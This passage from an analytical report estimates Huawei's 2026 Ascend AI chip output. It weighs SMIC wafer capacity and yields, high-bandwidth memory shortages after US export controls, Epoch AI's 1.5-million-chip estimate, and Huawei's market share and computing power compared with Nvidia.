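This stock greatly reduces the number of wafers SMIC has to make, because the 910's dies are large. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take nearly 1.1 million dies after allowing for packaging losses. At a yield of 30%, SMIC would need about 45,000 wafers to make all of those dies itself, more than it would need for 750,000 950PRs at a yield of 35%.

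SMIC probably had to make only some of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips used at least 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million with packaging losses. Adding the 910Cs expected in 2026 brings the total to roughly 3.5 million dies, about 600,000 more than TSMC supplied. JP Morgan estimated that Chinese factories made 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025 alone, so Huawei could probably make the 2026 910Cs from existing dies if it had enough memory.

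In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign parts during 2026. By late August, the 910C had sold out in China (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). An exhausted stock of dies could explain this, but so could strong demand or a lack of memory. Without TSMC's dies, Huawei depends on Chinese factories for all its Ascend processors, so SMIC's yield will matter more in 2027 than in 2026.

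### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's eight-month production time consists of six months for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a wafer on its 7-nanometre lines, and packaging adds 30 to 60 days, for a total of four or five months. Tom's Hardware compares the eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure covers only the wafer.

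Multiple patterning explains only part of the difference, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used only DUV light and was much quicker than SMIC's. 3DTested suggests that SMIC has too few of the better DUV machines, so wafers queue for them, or that its factories are generally less efficient.

If a chip takes eight months to make, SMIC had to start wafers by about the end of April to finish the chips in 2026. Chips ordered on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4, would have been ready around Christmas even if SMIC had started the wafers at once, too late to add much to the year's sales. JP Morgan's eight-month estimate was for the 910C, which is made on N+2, and the extra steps on N+3 could make the cutoff earlier.

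The schedule also means that Huawei took a large risk by committing to the 950PR before its largest private customers had agreed to buy it. ByteDance and Alibaba were still planning their orders in late March, when SMIC must already have started most of the wafers for the year's chips.

Late orders could still change what Huawei did with wafers already in production. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, so Huawei can decide which to make when packaging begins, about two months before the chip is ready. Until around the end of October, it could have used dies meant for 950DTs in 950PRs for delivery in 2026, if it had the right memory. SMIC could also have moved some of Huawei's wafers ahead of other customers' work. Better yields would have helped most. Raising the usable share of dies from 35% to 40% would have produced 14% more chips from the same wafers.

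### New factories and the machines for them

China wants to raise its output of advanced chips from less than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years, according to Nikkei Asia. One of its sources mentioned adding another 500,000 by 2030. Central and local governments help decide which chip designers get the capacity, and Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon.

SMIC is repeating its Shanghai production methods at its Beijing plants. It is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner say the government required SMIC to do this. Hua Hong is expected to reach only several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If its wafers take as long as SMIC's to become chips, those started in December 2026 will be ready in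 August 2027.

Several other factories have links to Huawei. PengXinWei runs test production lines for Huawei's chips. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the local government, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that two plants dedicated to Huawei could eventually exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines, though it is unclear who owns them. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates such plants. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

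Chipmaking equipment is the main obstacle to all these plans. Patel and colleagues write that China can import the ASML DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, even for certain SMIC sites. Chinese companies also rush to buy equipment in the months between a new American rule and the matching Dutch and Japanese ones. But an executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that the remaining restrictions made it hard to expand very quickly.

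Chinese chipmaking equipment is improving unevenly. American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically, but lithography is the weak point. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment showed a model of its next lithography machine in November 2026. It is a dry machine, and the finest DUV layers need an immersion machine, which sharpens the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The new machine could therefore replace foreign ones only on N+3's coarser layers.

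### SMIC's latest results

SMIC had almost no spare capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It used 97.3% of its capacity, up from 93.7% in the second quarter, and its revenue rose 6.1% to $3.19 billion (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). TrendForce reported after the second quarter that the company had planned to stay near 95% and keep the rest for research and development. SMIC expects revenue to grow another 4% to 6% in the fourth quarter (文, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, 2026).

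These figures are of little use for judging Ascend output, because advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. SMIC's monthly capacity is 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers, or roughly 496,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. At a yield of 35%, the 950PR needs less than 1% of that capacity. SMIC does not report N+3 separately, and an executive told Nikkei Asia that the company does not describe any of its plants as advanced.

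Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said on 13 November that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than the company expected. He cited power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which surround an accelerator in a server. He said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips might remain scarce after that.

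Huawei's roadmap will increase its need for wafers during that shortage. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to also use N+3, so Huawei will have to get most of its promised doubling in speed from more silicon per chip. If a 960 needs twice as much silicon as a 950, SMIC will have to supply twice as many wafers for Huawei to make the same number of chips. The next process, N+4, would fit about a fifth more transistors in the same area, but Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend to use it before late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to require quadruple patterning on more layers and to take longer to develop than N+3 did.

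## Memory supply as a limit on Ascend output

Most Ascend chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarcer in China than compute dies. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both regard HBM as the tighter limit on Huawei's output. The 950PR is probably an exception, because Huawei seems to have designed it around slower memory that China can make in large quantities.

### How memory makers build HBM

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A memory maker etches holes through each wafer and fills them with copper, which carries power and signals between the dies. It grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cuts out the dies, stacks eight or more of them and joins them with tiny solder bumps. A packaging company then places the stacks beside the compute dies on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring.

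The dies can crack or warp during stacking, and the joints between them can fail. Stacking gets harder as the stacks get taller. HBM comes in generations, from HBM2E through HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of the HBM3 dies made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable, and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly. On those assumptions, only about a quarter of the output is usable. If every added layer carried the same risk, 59% of 12-die stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

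Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as much memory from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, and earns a higher margin on the ordinary DRAM.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they forecast shipments of only 805,000 Ascends because Huawei lacked the HBM to finish more. For 2026, they estimated that China could make over 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 if it had only the HBM it made itself.

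Huawei was unlikely to come close to the ceiling of 5 million. At a yield of 30%, the dies would have taken about 35,000 wafers a month, more than half the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have. But even a tenth of the 5 million would have needed more HBM than they expected China to produce.

Beijing's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory supply limits Ascend output. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. The Chinese government presumably knows which parts its chipmakers lack, though negotiators may ask for what they think they can get.

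SMIC's production of compute dies is probably the limit again for the 950PR. If the chip doesn't use HBM, Huawei can make as many as its supplies of compute dies and ordinary DRAM allow.

### The controls of December 2024 and the stockpile

The US announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The controls cover memory equivalent to HBM2E or better, according to Wang and colleagues. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that the US could target HBM separately because memory companies make it separately from the processor.

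Chinese companies had expected the controls for months and bought heavily before they took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement and the deadline, a purchase AI Frontiers values at over $1 billion. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses.

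Patel and colleagues expected this foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use the last of it during 2026. After that, Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on what Chinese companies can make and on illicit imports.

### Two kinds of memory for one chip

Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions when CXMT was making plenty of ordinary DRAM but very little HBM. The 950PR, designed mainly for prefill, could use slower memory, so Huawei kept the fast memory for the 950DT.

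Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei describes the memory in both the 950PR and the 950DT as its own HBM, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). It calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, but has not said who makes them or how. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows large modules that seem to be memory but are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei.

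Epoch AI's description of the 950PR's memory is more convincing than Huawei's label, because Huawei could hardly have planned to ship 750,000 of the chips if they used real HBM. At 112 to 128 gigabytes each, they need 84 to 96 million gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to put about 23 million gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM into finished chips in 2026. The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second doesn't prove that it uses HBM, since Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 matches it with ordinary graphics memory.

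Ordinary DRAM was available in 2026 but no longer cheap. CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters to March 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. Together those increases more than quadrupled the price, so although Huawei avoided the HBM shortage with the 950PR, it still had to pay much more for memory.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by matching each type of Ascend with the memory available for it.

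| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | DRAM other than HBM, probably Chinese | Huawei's reported shipment plan |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and illicit imports in 2025 | Reported stockpile, assumed shares and losses |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | Forecast wafer capacity, assumed shares and yields |
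| 950DT | 80,000 | Illicit imports in 2026 | Indirect and speculative estimate |
| Total | 1.5 million | | |

The calculation for the 910C starts with the 13 million stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the 6.08 million stacks in 300,000 910Bs, which have four each, and 610,000 910Cs, which have eight. Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make those chips if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.

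That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000 of them. Epoch AI also assumes that illicit imports supplied part of the 2025 production, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000.

Huawei could not use the old stacks in the 950DT because they are too slow and hold too little data. The 950DT has four stacks and comes in 144-gigabyte and 96-gigabyte versions, both with a rated memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that the larger version uses 12-die stacks and the smaller one 8-die stacks. It assumes that Huawei will make the smaller version in 2026, because CXMT is more likely to be able to produce the shorter stacks.

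Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. It uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. It also allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so wafers started after July 2026 count towards 2027.

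The 80,000 chips attributed to illicit memory imports are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred the volume of memory from company revenues and an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and describes the result as a scenario rather than a point estimate. Reuters' sources said such memory typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the assumed price is too low, the same revenue implies less memory and therefore fewer chips.

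Small changes to the other assumptions also matter:

- If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile, it could make 300,000 910Cs in 2026. With 90%, it could make 560,000.
- If Huawei put the same amount of Chinese HBM into the 144-gigabyte 950DT, it could make 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.
- Counting CXMT's year-end capacity as if it applied all year, with no five-month delay, would quadruple the output from Chinese HBM to about 960,000. Epoch AI is right to allow for the delay, but the size of the effect shows how much depends on when CXMT expanded.

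Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the extremes of its confidence intervals reach 6%. Huawei would make more than 2 million Ascends if the whole difference between those figures came from the number of chips it produced, but part of it comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's output.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This matches Epoch AI's total but only partly supports it, because half of that total also comes from Huawei's reported plan. The other 750,000 chips come from a separate calculation. The Journal's figure was also an expectation, so it doesn't show that Huawei delivered the chips.

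### CXMT's expansion through 2028

CXMT has to supply most of the growth once the foreign memory is gone. The table combines Wang and colleagues' capacity estimates with the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get.

| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | HBM as a share of capacity | Huawei's share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | Not given |
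| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Huawei's share would grow from 22,500 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 65,000 at the end of 2028, nearly three times as many. But Huawei's roadmap lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the Ascend 960, three times as much as for the smaller 950DT. Unless CXMT gets more usable memory from each wafer, Huawei could make no more 960s a month at the end of 2028 than smaller 950DTs at the end of 2026, though each 960 would be about twice as fast.

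CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. It listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and contributed most of the 117.2 billion yuan that 12 listed Chinese memory chipmakers earned in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Nearly all of its sales are ordinary DRAM, and its prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect HBM production to grow because they think the government will press CXMT to make it.

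Export controls also cover some of the equipment for making HBM, but they have gaps. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT can run older stacking machines more slowly at little extra cost and can buy advanced equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the stack's vertical connections. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

Other Chinese companies may add to the supply later. YMTC, which mainly makes storage chips, is building a third factory in Wuhan that should start up around 2027 and devote about half its output to DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC is also developing the vertical connections needed for HBM, TrendForce reports.

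### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, which means making chips before the process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027.

CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. One of them said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. A company would normally wait for better yields before starting production,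 so CXMT's decision is good evidence that its customers badly need HBM.

This memory came too late for the chips Huawei sold in 2026. Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so wafers started in November would become finished chips in April 2027. Its estimate of 240,000 950DTs therefore depends on CXMT and XMC having made fast enough HBM earlier.

Chinese memory makers may not have made enough HBM. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-die HBM3 and might skip that generation. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The 240,000 chips in this part of Epoch AI's estimate would need almost a million working stacks, so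 the figure looks more likely to be too high than too low.

### The 950DT's arrival and price

The first 950DTs arrived on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2026. By 1 December they were running in the cluster in southern China and on DeepSeek's service. Xu did not expect large-scale supply until around the turn of the year, and no count of deliveries appears to be public.

The price rose sharply before the launch. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to Reuters. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the increase at 60% and says Huawei blamed a tight supply of components. Reuters' figures imply a July price of about 170,000 to 210,000 yuan, already well above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

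If Huawei delivers all the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate at early-2026 prices, it would need only about 30,000 950DTs at the September price to reach its forecast, compared with 55,000 at $20,000 each. Customers who ordered earlier may pay less, so Huawei might need to sell somewhat more. A shortage of Chinese HBM therefore threatens Huawei's 2027 sales more than its 2026 forecast, which depends mainly on the 950PR and on foreign memory bought before the controls.

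*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months. Huawei also cut the largest system planned for that chip from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts attributed the cut to limits on production and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (SETN, 2026). Customers could still buy several smaller systems, so the cut is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

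There is more direct evidence of a memory shortage for the 960. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Chinese companies can't make enough HBM and that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own. If customers supply the memory, Huawei will probably earn less on each chip, and its revenue could grow more slowly than its chip shipments.

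## How large Huawei's AI chip business is beside Nvidia's

Revenue of $12 billion would probably make Huawei the largest seller of AI chips in China in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much worldwide in about ten days, and Nvidia supplies more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

### Share of China's market

Huawei's forecast is 57% of the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to earn from AI chips in China in 2026. Huawei's share of the whole market must be lower, because the $21 billion excludes foreign suppliers. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters to 25 October. Adding $3.3 billion to the total would give Huawei about 49% of the market, close to Bernstein's December 2025 forecast of half.

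Nvidia probably had other revenue from China. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026, when few licensed H200s had arrived. IDC did not specify which products these were or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add $6.8 billion to the market. Huawei's share would then be 39% and Nvidia's about a third.

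Published estimates of market share vary even more. The table includes IDC's count, reported by TechNode, and a TrendForce forecast, reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

| Estimate | What it measures | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, with Huawei's forecast | Revenue of Chinese suppliers, 2026 | Huawei 57% |
| Bernstein | China's AI chip market, 2026 | Huawei about 50%, Nvidia 8% |
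| TrendForce | AI servers in China, 2026 | Chinese chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own chips 23%, foreign suppliers 21% |
| IDC | Accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3% |

IDC's figures cover only the first half of the year, and Huawei expected to ship most of its 950PRs in the second. Huawei's first-half shipments rose to 572,000 from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's fell by 44%. If Nvidia ships as many accelerators in the second half as in the first, Huawei needs to ship 784,000 to pass it for the year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 would leave about 930,000 for the second half, which would be enough.

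TrendForce's forecast counts servers, which usually hold several accelerators each, but that alone can't explain why its figures differ from IDC's. For 2025, TrendForce gave foreign suppliers 34% of AI servers, while IDC gave Nvidia and AMD 59% of accelerators. For both to be right, the average foreign server would have to hold nearly three times as many accelerators as the average Chinese one. More likely, the two firms include different products, or IDC counts more of the chips that enter China indirectly. Smuggling probably explains little of the difference, since The Straits Times describes the smuggled quantities of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest.

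Chips that internet companies design for themselves also complicate the comparison. TrendForce puts them in a separate category, while IDC counts Alibaba's T-Head as a supplier alongside Huawei. Revenue estimates may leave out the T-Head chips that Alibaba keeps for its own data centres.

Huawei is far ahead of its Chinese rivals on any of these measures. IDC's percentages imply that in six months T-Head shipped about 140,000 accelerators, Cambricon 100,000, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 80,000 and the chip designer Hygon 60,000. Together they shipped about a third fewer than Huawei. Cambricon had reportedly aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026, so by the end of June it had reached about a fifth of that target. Huawei's lead is larger in computing power, where it accounts for about 80% of what Chinese chip designers produce, according to Epoch AI.

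Some headlines about Huawei overtaking Nvidia refer to Chinese companies as a group. The AP report *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described "companies like Huawei" passing Nvidia in June, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the Chinese share above half in July. IDC's figures are consistent with this, since the five Chinese companies in the table together had 47% of shipments and IDC tracks six others.

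Huang has said that US policy forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, 凤凰网 reports. Huawei's $12 billion forecast is 24% of that, and the $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers is 42%, so Huang was probably describing what China would buy if it could get as many chips as it wanted.

### Ten days of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the 13 weeks to 25 October 2026, or almost $1.2 billion a day. That was more than $18 billion above the previous quarter, an increase larger than the $12 billion Huawei expects from AI chips in the whole year.

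Huawei's AI chip revenue is also growing more slowly than Nvidia's. Huawei forecast a 60% increase for 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier. Huawei's $7.5 billion for 2025 equalled about 13 days of Nvidia's sales at that autumn's rate, while the $12 billion forecast equals about ten days at the current rate. Huawei has therefore fallen further behind Nvidia worldwide, although it has gained on Nvidia in China.

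Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment, and Huawei's may not. Even if a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from products that Huawei leaves out, $12 billion would equal only 13 or 14 days of comparable Nvidia sales, instead of ten.

The gap in revenue is much larger than the gap in the number of chips. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia earns 36 times as much from data centres as Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips that year, only about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia earns much more per chip because each one is far more powerful and many are sold in complete systems. It also charges well above what its products cost to make, with a gross margin of about 75%.

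### Computing power in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI adds up chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak FP8 speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead.

An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, based on Huawei's advertised 1 petaflop. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI study, puts a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. The table uses these values to convert the estimated number of chips into H100 equivalents.

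| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 868,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. That is 3.8% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with 6.6 times the computing power on average, so its total would be about 26 times as large.

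The figure may be a little lower, because the 950s that Huawei sells have some of their cores switched off. At the speeds Huawei lists for those versions, its total would be between 760,000 and 820,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% to 3.6% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also makes fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expects, its share will be even smaller.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, is far more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That would be true only if Huawei started from less than 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is close to that only if it is limited to Ascends with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The think tank's number is therefore a poor guide to what Huawei can ship in 2026,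 when the company still has foreign parts and can use slower memory in the 950PR.

IDC's accelerator counts don't show which company supplied more computing power to China, because that depends on which products each one sold. Huawei's 572,000 accelerators were equivalent to at most about 435,000 H100s, if all of them were 910Cs. Nvidia's 678,000 would be equivalent to only 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all B200s.

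### What the unit leaves out

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, warns against relying on operations per second alone. Memory speed, networking and software also affect how much useful work a chip does.

Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would together have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's chips would have as much as roughly 21 million H100s, so Huawei's share would be about 5%. Most of Huawei's bandwidth would come from the 910C and the 950DT. The 950PR would make up half of its chips but provide less than a third of their bandwidth.

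The effect of software is harder to judge. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent figures suggest, because CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, is immature. DeepSeek got better performance from the 950DT than its arithmetic speed alone would predict, but few of Huawei's customers can tune their software as well.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed can therefore be a poor measure of progress in inference, the main market for the 950PR.

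Whether Ascend chips are good value also depends on the measure. Epoch AI compared the 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, with Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. The B300 offered 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two tied on memory bandwidth per dollar. By September, Huawei was quoting roughly $37,000 for the 950DT, which would give the B300 over six times as much FP4 speed per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies can't buy the B300 directly, so many will pay Huawei's price anyway.

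### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to check how much computing power Huawei has installed there. They estimated how much heat each building's cooling equipment can remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside can use. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei could have installed, based on those available about four months before each building opened.

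One zone of the campus was excluded because its buildings have too little cooling for AI servers. Four other buildings have enough, and three of those were operating by August. One sign that they were operating was a coloured blur on the cooling fans in the images, which showed that the blades were turning.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

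Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s, so one American data centre has more computing power than all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Horinger is a fair site to compare with Colossus 2, because Cottier and Bye looked across China's main data-centre regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei's Horinger site may also help explain why the $12 billion forecast is lower than reported chip prices suggest. Huawei owns the chips there, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so they would not count as sales. The two buildings that opened in May and August 2026 would hold about 82,000 910Cs, which Huawei could have sold for about $1.1 billion at the price reported early in the year.

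Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start operating in late December 2026, raising the campus's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth building, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s, should open in early 2028 and raise the total to 141,000. The campus would then have about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

### The Ascend 960 and the gap per chip

Huawei has moved up the release of its next chips, which could reduce Nvidia's lead sooner than the 2025 roadmap implied. According to Cooter, the Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and the 960R in the third quarter, three months early.

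Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at FP4. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, which is the ratio between Nvidia's new Rubin chip, at 35 petaflops, and the Ascend 950, at 2 petaflops. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had already shipped Rubin systems.

Epoch AI's projection seems to assume that the 960 arrives at the end of 2027, as Huawei originally planned. If the 960DT comes out early and doubles the 950's FP4 speed to 4 petaflops, Rubin will be a little under nine times as fast as the 960DT. That gap would still be wider than the B300's lead, but only half as wide as projected. Huawei would have to make the 960DT in large numbers for the earlier date to matter much, and it is already short of memory for the chip.

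Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200. The B200 launched in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it connects more of them. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that the competitiveness of whole systems "matters more than ever". He thinks better packaging, optical networks and joint design of hardware and software are narrowing the effective gap.

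Xu claims that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system, but the Huawei machine has 8,192 chips and Nvidia's has 72. Because Huawei uses 114 times as many chips, Xu's figures imply that a Rubin chip is about 17 times as fast as an Ascend 950, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's ratio. World Energy quotes Xu as claiming 56.8 times as many processors, rather than 114, because Nvidia originally counted the two dies in each Rubin chip separately and called the system the NVL144.

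In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips, but Epoch AI writes that it can't with 8,192. Its 8,192-chip SuperPoD instead connects chips in stages, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full machine. Data crossing between groups passes through shared links that can become congested.

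Huawei advertises network bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second for each chip, or about 1 terabyte in each direction. This is the speed of the chip's own connection to the network, and data may travel more slowly over longer distances. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to assess the whole network, such as how much data can pass between the machine's two halves at once.

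The design particularly suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, which spread well over many chips and send only small messages between them. If the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, the slower long-distance links matter less. Google also links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into one system, though with a different network layout, so size alone does not make Huawei's machine unrealistic.

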